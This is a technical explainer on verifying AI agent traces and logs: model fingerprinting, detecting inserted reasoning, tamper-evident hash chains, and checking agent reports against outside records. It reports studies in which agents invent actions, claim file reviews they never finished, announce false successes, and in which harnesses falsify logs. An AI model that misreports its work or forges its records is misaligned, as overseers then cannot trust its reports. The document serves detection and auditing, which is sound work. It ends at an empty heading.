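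Thinking Machines Lab found that, in ordinary inference, a server given exactly the same batch computes exactly the same result. Differences between outputs therefore don't come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. Hardware, software and numerical precision also affect the output, and Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured when each makes outputs diverge.

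Thinking Machines Lab wrote "batch-invariant" kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical. A speed test that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. The slowdown has since shrunk. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch's shape constant instead of changing the arithmetic, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to response times, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant kernels with negligible overhead during generation.

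If a provider runs the model deterministically, an assessor can test for an exact match instead of making the statistical comparison. The log then has to include the complete prompt, any random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws), and the hardware and software versions, because a different chip or software release can change the output. If several thousand tokens reproduce exactly, the text is almost certainly this model's output under those settings, though someone could have generated it later than the log states. On an ordinary server, which does not run deterministically, a failure to reproduce the text is not evidence of forgery.

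### Checks that tolerate rounding

Some methods accept small numerical differences and look for large ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint while the model runs. Every 32 tokens, the software saves a compact encoding of the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer. Rounding disturbs these values least. A verifier later passes the logged text through the same model and checks whether the large values agree.

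These fingerprints have an important limitation for traces because they show only that the text and the internal values match, not that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the model over it to obtain the fingerprints, and pass the check. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could similarly generate the text with a small model and the fingerprints with the large one.

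Karvonen and colleagues close this gap with a method called Token-DiFR, which uses the random seed. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ the temperature and $g_i$ the random number, the software selects the token with the largest $\ell_i + T g_i$. A verifier with the seed can regenerate every $g_i$ and work out which token, $\hat{t}$, should have won. The logged token $t^*$ then receives the penalty

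$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

which is zero if the two tokens are the same. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match, and rounding explains the rest. A forger has very little room, because at most positions only one token is acceptable.

| Method | Needed besides the weights and prompt | Result in tests | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Nothing | Needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR for faults such as compressed weights | A cheat who tunes the temperature |
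| TOPLOC | 258 bytes saved per 32 tokens | No errors in telling apart models, altered prompts and two levels of precision | How the software chose the tokens; very small changes to prompt or weights |
| Activation-DiFR | A smaller fingerprint, 25–75% cheaper to send than TOPLOC's | Detects weights compressed to 4 bits from 2 tokens | How the software chose the tokens |
| Token-DiFR | The seed and the sampling procedure | Detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens | Some slight changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, when hardware varies |

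These methods require little computation. Ong and colleagues report that creating TOPLOC's fingerprints adds 0.26 milliseconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking is faster than generating because the model can process all the logged tokens in parallel. Getting the provider's cooperation is harder, since the provider must save the fingerprints when the text is generated or disclose the seed.

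No seed is necessary at temperature zero, so Karvonen and colleagues used that setting in November 2025 to audit five companies that served the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts and replayed the answers on their own copy of the model. The scores for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with what those companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged further, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for arranging the conversation, with an older system prompt. An assessor who rebuilds the clinic's prompt with the wrong template could get a similar mismatch from a genuine trace.

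### Testing whether an API serves the advertised model

If the provider saved neither a fingerprint nor a seed, an outsider can still test the service. API-TAIL scores 200 responses with the formula above, finds the temperature that centres the whole batch, and then counts the responses that are still atypical. It adjusts for temperature because honest providers use different temperatures and hidden instructions, which shift all the scores together. A substitute model tends to produce some responses that stay atypical at any temperature.

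TokenRhythm tried this on 26 apparently honest services for two open models. The highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. In simulated fraud, where a substitute answered a tenth of the requests, the audit caught the fraud at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Two older tests, adapted to the same conditions, caught none of it. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges. But *API-TAIL* performed badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. With normal user settings, it never detected the substitute when it supplied a tenth of the responses, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied a quarter. This is a serious weakness because an older version is a likely substitute for a newer one.

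API-TAIL needs the weights of the advertised model. Other tests compare answers with a reference sample, which a tester could collect from a closed model's official API. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeats trivial questions many times and compares the distributions of one-token answers. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the distributions of an agent's tool choices, and distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions it tested. Both methods need a trustworthy reference. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, cites a technique for training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

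These tests check a service as it is now, but the clinic's trace may be months old. A good result gives some reason to think the hosting company was also honest when the trace was produced. It can't verify the individual transcript, which might have come from one of the few requests that went to a substitute model.

### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

A provider that keeps its weights secret could offer evidence that doesn't require an outsider to run the model. One source is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. In hardware attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of software when it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key from the manufacturer. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends attestation to generative models that run across ordinary processors and graphics chips, so that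 a signed statement can link an output to a particular model and a measured machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) considers trusted environments the only practical way to protect inference at present.

Attestation moves trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer. According to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the customer must then trust the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. Attestation also requires particular graphics chips and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) removes the need to trust the graphics chip by checking its results inside a protected processor, but still assumes that the protected hardware and the code on it are sound. Someone also has to confirm that the signed fingerprint belongs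 to the model named in the log.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the manufacturer. In Song's system, the provider publishes a commitment, which is a kind of sealed description of its weights, hidden instructions and rule for choosing tokens. After each response, a background program proves that random samples of the computation matched the commitment. The proof covers the hidden chain of thought without revealing it. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but producing one took 450 seconds on a graphics chip for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

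Song's default settings accept a response even if just under half of its tokens break the rule. They suit a customer who suspects that a cheap model is generating most of the text. They would not protect the clinic's sentence about unopened files, because the system is not designed to catch small changes to the output. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds far less overhead, about 1% of the provider's time on a ten-second run, but does not prove that the whole computation was correct.

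### Reasoning that someone inserted or edited

Even when a server runs the right model on attested hardware, the prompt can contain text falsely presented as the model's earlier output. Safety researchers insert such text deliberately, a technique they call prefilling. For example, they use it to test whether a model will continue misconduct begun in a fabricated earlier turn.

Suppose a program at the clinic had inserted the sentence "These scans are duplicates" into the agent's reasoning, and the model then requested the deletion. The request is genuine, because the model computed it from the text it received. But the model did not write the sentence about duplicates, so a transcript that attributes it to the model misstates its identity in the archival sense. The run is good evidence of what the model does when its reasoning contains that sentence, but no evidence that the model would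 have reached the false belief unaided.

Recomputing the token log-probabilities may reveal inserted text, but a short insertion barely changes the overall average. If 20 inserted tokens average −1.91 in a 2,000-token trace that otherwise averages −0.83, the overall average falls only to −0.84. The assessor should therefore score each passage separately and look for an unusually surprising stretch between normal ones. Without the seed, this is weak evidence, since an ordinary change of subject can look similar and an inserted sentence may be quite predictable.

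If the checker has the seed, the inserted tokens should often differ from the ones it calculates, while the continuation should match. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test inserted passages, but text generated with the wrong seed is a reasonable stand-in. They measured the chance that a faulty sample scores worse than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For their most difficult model, it was 0.87 with 10 tokens, 0.98 with 30 and 0.9999 with 100. One inserted sentence would therefore be near the limit of detection, and a paragraph should be fairly easy to detect. Fingerprints such as TOPLOC's would not reveal the insertion if the software computed them on the altered text.

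If someone edits the file after the run has ended, the later tokens may fit the new wording badly, because the model produced them from the original wording. If the edit came before the model continued, the later tokens fit the edited text. A deletion at that stage may leave no tokens to score that the model didn't write, and only a saved copy of an earlier request would reveal it.

A model can sometimes identify text that it did not write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing against the option that each model consistently preferred. They then asked each model whether any of the earlier text was not its own. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never mistook its own text for an insertion.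 With more explicit prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. For this and other closed models, however, the researchers had to put the "reasoning" in the visible answer, so the results may not carry over to native hidden reasoning.

Outside this controlled setting, the answers were less dependable. On long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Some models were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and removing the tags changed its answers. When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the alteration.

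Open models did worse in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which altered the reasoning of four of them on science and mathematics questions. The models detected changes at chance level without a warning and usually did only a little better with one, even when half of the reasoning had been removed. When told that one step had changed, they located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions, but a paraphrased or missing step only a few per cent of the time. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, which suggests that they react to oddities in the text and do not remember writing it.

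A trace may contain inserted text even if the model never complains about its earlier reasoning, and a model that disowns a passage may be mistaken. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without saying that anything was wrong. An abrupt reversal in a trace is a reason to look more closely at the text before it, though models also change course in ordinary reasoning.

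## Keeping logs so that later changes show

The tests above look for signs of alteration in a finished text, often long after the run. An organisation can make later changes much easier to detect by setting up its logging before the run. Careful reading is a poor substitute for this, because readers miss many alterations. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered one item in each of 115 agent records, for example by reporting a failed test as passed, and asked readers which copies were altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%.

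### Where to write the log

If the agent's commands can alter the log, the agent might delete it even during a routine clean-up of a full disk. The harness should write the log under a separate user account or, better, send it to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

By analogy with InterPARES requirement A.2, on access, the clinic could give its logging service the right to create entries and a named manager the right to move or destroy them, while the agent would have neither right.

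Even when the log is protected from the agent, the harness is still the only program writing to it. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Harnesses also lose material by accident. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the coding harness SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Such gaps affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Other harnesses did much better. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

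The researchers found the gaps because they kept a second log outside the harness. One part of it copied every request and reply passing between the harness and the model, and another recorded each process that started and each file that changed. Both are necessary because a harness can send the model the same false result that it writes in its own log. In one test, a modified harness changed failed test results to passes on 11 runs. The copied messages contained the false results, but the separately recorded exit codes revealed the failures in all 11 runs.

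A separate log also needs backups to meet requirement A.3, on loss. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a storage migration destroys an hour of approval records, so nobody can tell whether a person approved one of the agent's e-mails.

The clinic also has to decide what happens when the logging service is down. The open-source logging library *waxseal* lets the agent carry on and counts the entries it failed to write. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes instead that no lasting change may happen without a record. That rule suits deletions, because the clinic can postpone a clean-up but may not be able to recover a deleted folder. For commands that only read files, the clinic can usually tolerate missing entries if they are counted.

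### A three-entry hash chain

A cryptographic hash is a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash.

In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

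Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is an agreed starting value. The technique is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. The table shows three entries from the clinic's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed folders and dates of last use | 7c1e |
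| 2 | Deleted old-scans | b940 |
| 3 | Started the backup | 2fd8 |

To check an entry, an assessor recomputes its hash from its content and the previous entry's stored hash. If someone changes entry 2 to "Deleted temp-files", its recomputed hash is e35a instead of b940, so entry 2 fails. Entry 3 still passes because the stored hash it depends on, b940, has not changed.

If the forger replaces b940 with e35a, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because its hash now comes out as 61c7 instead of 2fd8. If the forger then replaces 2fd8 with 61c7, every check inside the file passes, and only someone who recorded the old final hash can detect the change.

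| What the forger changed | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Final hash against an outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Matches |
| Entry 2 and its hash | Passes | Passes | Fails | Matches |
| Entry 2 and both later hashes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Differs |

Rebuilding a chain of a million entries is no harder in principle than rebuilding a short one, because the hash function is public and a computer can recalculate the hashes. Shortening the chain is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If someone cuts off the last entries, the log looks as if the run had ended earlier.

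### Signatures, witnesses and checkpoints

The logging service can make a log harder to rebuild by signing each entry with a private key. A forger without the key can recompute the hashes but not the signatures. A method that needs less computation is to mix a secret key into every hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tried five kinds of tampering on logs protected this way, 100 times each, and detected every attempt. But the simulated attacker never had the key, so the test is weak evidence that the method would catch an insider who has it.

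The key therefore has to be out of the agent's reach. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a proposed logging protocol, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so the agent cannot forge its own history. The waxseal library protects earlier entries if a key is stolen later. After sealing each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of that key and discards the old one. An intruder who steals the current key can forge future entries but cannot recover earlier keys. Whoever verifies the log keeps the starting key on another machine. If that copy is lost, nobody can check the seals, and anyone who obtains it can generate every later key and forge the log from the beginning.

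None of this restrains the log's owner, who can re-sign anything signed with their own keys. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes, an append-only log that an organisation runs itself still requires outsiders to trust that organisation. The organisation can remove this dependence by giving outsiders a checkpoint, which is the latest hash and the number of entries. If the clinic e-mails a checkpoint to its accountant every evening, it can't later change or remove the entries covered by that checkpoint without contradicting the one the accountant holds, and the accountant never sees a patient's name.

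The clinic could still rewrite any entries made since the last checkpoint, so more frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries open to change. It could also keep two logs and send checkpoints from one to the accountant and from the other to its insurer. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) warns of this weakness in the public logs of website certificates. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach) recommends that recipients compare their checkpoints or that the log's owner publish them. Its design assumes that at least one incorruptible auditor examines the log.

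A model provider can also act as a witness if it stores its customers' requests. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched their outside log byte for byte.

### Merkle trees

Checking an old entry in a hash chain against a recent checkpoint can mean recomputing a long stretch of the chain. Crosby and Wallach estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million events. Their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

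A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root, which serves as the checkpoint. In a log of seven entries, someone proves that entry 4 is present by supplying three hashes: the hash of entry 3, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 7. The verifier hashes entry 4, combines the result with these three in turn, and should arrive at the published root.

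Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The clinic could show a patient's lawyer the entry for the deletion, with its proof, and keep every other patient's entries private.

The tree also provides a short proof that a newer log extends an older one. If the clinic published a root at four entries and another at seven, the proof is the combined hash of entries 5 to 7. Hashing the old root with this combined hash must give the new root, which is possible only if the first four entries are unchanged.

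### The Agent Audit Trail proposal

Harnesses use many log formats, which makes their logs hard to compare. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual in March and revised it in August. Sharif intends the format to meet the logging duty in the EU AI Act. The draft gives August 2026 as the start of that duty, while Zhao gives December 2027 at the earliest.

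Every entry must have twelve fields.

| Fields | What they record |
|---|---|
| `record_id`, `session_id`, `parent_record_id` | The entry, its run and the entry before it |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | The agent and its software version |
| `timestamp`, `record_phase` | The time of the event, and whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome` | What the agent did and how it ended |
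| `trust_level` | How strongly the agent's identity was verified, from L0 to L4 |
| `prev_hash` | The SHA-256 hash of the entire previous entry |

The model identifier, signatures and external timestamps are all optional, which is a serious weakness for anyone who later wants to test which model produced a text.

The software puts each entry into a standard layout before hashing it, so the order of the fields does not affect the hash. Each entry's hash is stored in the next entry, so a change to the final entry could go undetected unless the recorder signs it. The closing entry also contains a hash for the whole session, which Sharif recommends storing elsewhere as a checkpoint.

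The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. The entry for the clinic's delete command would name the tool and give a hash of its parameters, but would not contain the words "old-scans". The log can include the reasoning only as an optional hash. If the clinic stores the full transcript separately, an assessor can hash it and compare the result with the logged hash. Without the transcript, an assessor can't tell from the hash what the model wrote. Short parameters are easier to recover, because someone who knows the format can hash every folder name on the server until one matches.

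The August version added `record_phase` because implementers of the first version pointed out that a log written after an action cannot show that a check came before it. The field is only a declaration by the recorder. One "pre_execution" entry in the draft's example lists the action's duration as 145 milliseconds, which no recorder could have known beforehand. At level L2 and above, the draft also recommends a recorder independent of the agent.

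*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Sharif's draft includes no evaluation. In one of the competing drafts, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) define a format that captures the exchanged messages themselves. Such a log would be more useful for judging written reasoning but would also expose more personal data.

### Recording claims and evidence

Sharif's format records events, while Chang and Chang's TRACE, published in July 2026, records the argument for a decision. Its fields include the claim and its type, the premises, the evidence, the warrants (the assumptions that connect evidence to claim), possible objections, missing evidence and a verdict.

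For the clinic, the claim might be that deleting old-scans is a safe way to free space. The evidence would be the dates of last use, and the warrant would be that nobody needs files that nobody opens. Once written out, that warrant looks doubtful for medical images. The field for missing evidence might list whether other copies exist, and the verdict could then be to defer the deletion. An event log would record the deletion without showing this weak step in the reasoning.

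A TRACE record is also easier to mistake for an explanation of the model's behaviour. Any program may write one, and a single model call can fill in every field. The record can therefore contain a sound argument for deleting the folder even if the model chose to delete it because of the former employee's note. Chang and Chang cite evidence that chains of thought misreport the causes of answers, and they offer the format for checking how well a claim is supported. They illustrate it with worked examples and leave a full trial to future work.

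TRACE forbids changes to stored records and adds corrections as new revisions. Someone could still break this rule, so an outsider would need hashes and checkpoints to detect a breach. The clinic could use both formats by storing the TRACE record separately and putting its hash in the event log.

### False and missing entries in a valid chain

A hash chain protects whatever the recorder wrote, including errors and false entries. Dai and colleagues added a chain to the coding tool aider and made the tool falsify its log during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, but comparison with the outside log exposed every falsification.

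*Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals because it guarantees the integrity of recorded events, but not that every event reaches the recorder. Zhao accordingly splits the common claim that "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" in two. To test integrity, assessors check the signatures and the chain against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds. To test completeness, they need a separate record that the agent does not write. Even then, an event missing from both records goes undetected, and assessors can show only that they detected no tampering, not that the log is tamper-proof.

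### Wrong clocks and false alarms

Sharif's format requires that times never run backwards within a session, but a clock that is an hour slow throughout the run still satisfies this rule. An unaltered log can break it if the server corrects a fast clock partway through. A time-stamping authority can help by signing an entry's hash together with the time on its own clock. Sharif estimates that this takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per request. The signature proves that the entry existed by that time, but not when the event happened.

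Matching hashes is also a stricter test than archival integrity, because converting the clinic's log to another format changes its bytes, and so its hashes, even if the content stays the same. The clinic should keep the original file with any converted copy.

Software updates can cause the same trouble on a larger scale. The waxseal documentation describes a production system whose developers added fields to the hashed part of each entry without marking the new format. Every older entry then failed its check, which looked like mass tampering. The library now stores a format identifier with each entry and reports entries in an unfamiliar format as "unverifiable" instead of altered.

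Sharif's verification procedure flags any mismatch as tampering, although the draft lists crashes and storage faults among the causes. An assessor who finds a broken chain should therefore ask about updates and crashes around the time of the break, and check whether a backup copy passes verification, before accusing anyone of tampering.

### How much to keep

Tests to determine which model wrote a text need its exact words, and so do experiments that rerun a task with one line of the prompt removed. Hashes cannot replace the text for either purpose, which is a strong reason to keep full transcripts.

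Storage is rarely the main obstacle. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year, not counting the content. Dai and colleagues calculated that their external log had to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. In practice it was 2.78 times their size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

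Full retention is harder to reconcile with privacy, because the clinic's transcripts may contain patients' names, file listings and passwords. The waxseal library can remove secrets before it hashes or stores anything, but the hash then matches only the redacted text, so nobody can use it to confirm the original. Sharif offers an optional hash of the unredacted content. That hash can later confirm a surviving copy, but someone could also use it to guess short content.

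Erasing an entry would normally break the chain. Sharif replaces the entry with a deletion notice that includes the original hash, so the next entry still has a hash to match. This method can be used to hide a mistake as easily as to erase a patient's data. The chain also does not protect the reason stated in the notice, because the next entry matches only the original hash. An assessor who finds such a notice should ask for the request that led to it. Crosby and Wallach's tree can also prove that the owner deleted only events of an agreed kind.

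Subject to any legal minimum retention period, the clinic could sensibly encrypt full transcripts in a separate store, delete routine ones after a few months, and keep those of runs that changed or deleted files for longer. It could keep the chain of hashes after deleting the text. If a patient complained later, the clinic could use the hashes to check whether a transcript the provider still held had been altered, but it could not recover one that everybody had deleted.

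## Checking recorded actions against outside evidence

Even when a log is unaltered, an assessor needs evidence from outside the transcript to check whether the logged actions had their intended effects and whether the agent's account of them is right.

The harness's record of a command, the model's report of what it did, and the command's actual effect, if any, can differ even when nobody has tampered with anything. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a group of Claude agents that tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. An accurate log would list about 300 attempts, and a reader who took it as a list of people contacted would greatly overestimate how many people the agents reached.

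### Matching claims to outside sources

The assessor first splits the agent's report into claims, such as the three in the clinic agent's closing message. The assessor must then check each claim against a source that the agent did not write and could not alter.

| Claim | Outside source | Details to match |
|---|---|---|
| The disk was full | The server's monitoring records | Which disk, and its free space just before the deletion |
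| The old scans are gone | The file system's history, or a fresh listing of the disk | The folder's full path, the time, and the account that deleted it |
| The backup has run | The backup company's record of what it received | The upload's identifier, time and size |

The other party's records are often the best source, because neither the agent nor the clinic keeps them. Suppose the backup company's records show that it received 2 gigabytes that night instead of the usual 40. The harness correctly logged that the backup program had finished, but most of the clinic's files were not backed up.

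A tool call's identifier usually means nothing outside the harness and the provider. Outside systems assign their own identifiers, such as message or transaction numbers, and matching is easy if the harness saved these in the tool result. Otherwise the assessor has to match by time, account and content. To correct for a wrong clock, the assessor can compare the times the two systems give for an event that both certainly recorded, such as the start of the upload. If the agent uses the manager's login, outside records may not distinguish its actions from the manager's, so the clinic should give the agent its own account.

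Genuine evidence can come from the wrong time or version. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents. One agent made a correction and reported that it was "already on that PR", meaning a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project. The correction existed, but the agent had made it more than an hour after the project accepted the pull request. Another agent reported that its new version of a service was running and healthy. The health check had passed, but the result named an older version. Yang and colleagues therefore counted a later check as evidence only if it concerned the same target, conditions and state of the work as the original claim.

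Once the assessor has matched what can be matched, the pattern of agreement suggests what went wrong.

| Harness's log | Model's report | Outside source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | The action took place, if the sources are independent |
| Present | Present | Absent | The attempt failed, reached the wrong target, or left no trace in that source |
| Absent | Present | Absent | The model reported an action it never took |
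| Absent | Present | Present | The log is incomplete, or someone else acted |
| Present | Absent | Present | The model left the action out of its report |
| Absent | Absent | Present | The log is incomplete, or the action was not the agent's |

Before deciding that a model invented an action, the assessor should check whether it passed the work to a subagent, a second agent it started to handle part of the task. Someone with only the main agent's log could mistake a subagent's real work for a fabrication. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that coding tools store subagents' activity in different ways, and had to collect those separate records before counting what each run had read.

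Some claims will remain unresolved. Yang and colleagues set aside 56 of 395 disputed claims because the surviving records did not show the state of the work.

### How often agents misreport their work

In April 2025 the research group Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model told users it had run programs and gave them the supposed results, although it had no tool for running code. A complete transcript is enough to disprove such a claim, because it contains no tool call. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful during training. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure.

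The problem persists in newer models. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. The files for each task fitted within every model's context window. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in the tool results. Even so, 67.9% of 1,140 runs left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. The three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which came after the change in training, claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

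Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. But they made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so their percentages don't apply to agents' work in general.

Yang and colleagues studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in the agent's records. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate may differ for company projects.

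Invented actions seem to be a small part of the problem. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what real work had achieved, while only 3.8% misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. One agent, for example, merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. An assessor who checks only whether each logged action took place would miss this error.

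Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared customer-service agents' closing messages with the state of a simulated company's database. The agent announced success in 616 of 1,730 failed runs. This happened in 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The prospect of an outside check may discourage false claims. However, telecom was the only setting with such a check and had just 15 false successes, and Advani does not treat the difference as proof of this explanation.

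Developers' own figures can be far lower. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a classifier looked for training episodes where the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are consistent with the other studies because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases and Anthropic divides by all episodes, while the highest rates elsewhere are shares of failed or unfinished runs. Someone investigating a task already known to have gone wrong should expect a misleading report much more often than the overall rate suggests.

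An AI model can do some of the checking, but its accuracy depends on what it compares. Advani had five models from 2024 and 2025 read whole runs and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Given one false success and one real one, the best model rated the false one more suspicious only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the task was complete.

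Yang and colleagues had the newer GPT-6 Astra split each report into claims and compare every claim with the run's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%. The researchers decided which claims were unfaithful by reading the same records, so the test does not show how well the method works when those records are wrong.

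### Whether an answer depended on a cited document

Agents also cite documents as the basis for their answers. A log can confirm that the agent opened a document, but the answer may have come from the model's training or from something else in the prompt. An evaluator can test whether the answer depended on the document by removing it, generating the answer again and measuring how much the answer changes.

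Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system for such tests in *ProvenAI*. They gave a small Qwen model 7,405 questions that each require facts from more than one document. The model received ten passages per question and could cite at most two. It answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, and its citations scored 71.55% on average for agreement with the documents that the benchmark lists as necessary. The model therefore often cited the right documents and still gave a wrong answer. Neither figure measures whether the documents influenced its answers.

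Measuring influence takes about eleven runs per question, one with all ten passages and one without each. Faizan and Alharthi switched this test off for the full set and report it for a single question, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. They scored the influence of each document $r_i$ as

$$\phi(r_i) = 0.8\,\Delta a + 0.2\,\Delta c$$

where $\Delta a$ is the change in the answer's words after the removal and $\Delta c$ is the change in its citations. Each runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The model had cited exactly the two documents it should have. By this score one of them was influential and the other was not, while seven of the eight uncited documents were.

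That result needs caution. It comes from one question, and the label "influential" is relative, because the system applies it to any document whose score is at or above a threshold that depends on the median for that question. The ten scores averaged 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest was at least 0.65. Removing any document, including the supposedly weak ones, changed most of the answer's wording. Some of that change may be rephrasing. For example, "Yes, both were American" and "They share a nationality" have no words in common, so they would give the maximum $\Delta a$ even though they mean the same thing.

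For the clinic's agent, a better measure would be whether it still deletes the same folder without the document. The assessor should repeat the run several times with and without the document, and also with an irrelevant document removed, to see how much the behaviour varies when nothing relevant has changed.

A document may have influenced an answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would. Removing a document can also make the chosen word less likely without changing the choice. In Faizan and Alharthi's example, a word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the model still selects it. ContextCite, an earlier method they describe, removes random combinations of passages and estimates each passage's effect on the answer's probability. It can detect such shifts, but only when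 the assessor can see the model's probabilities.

### Estimating how much of a log is missing

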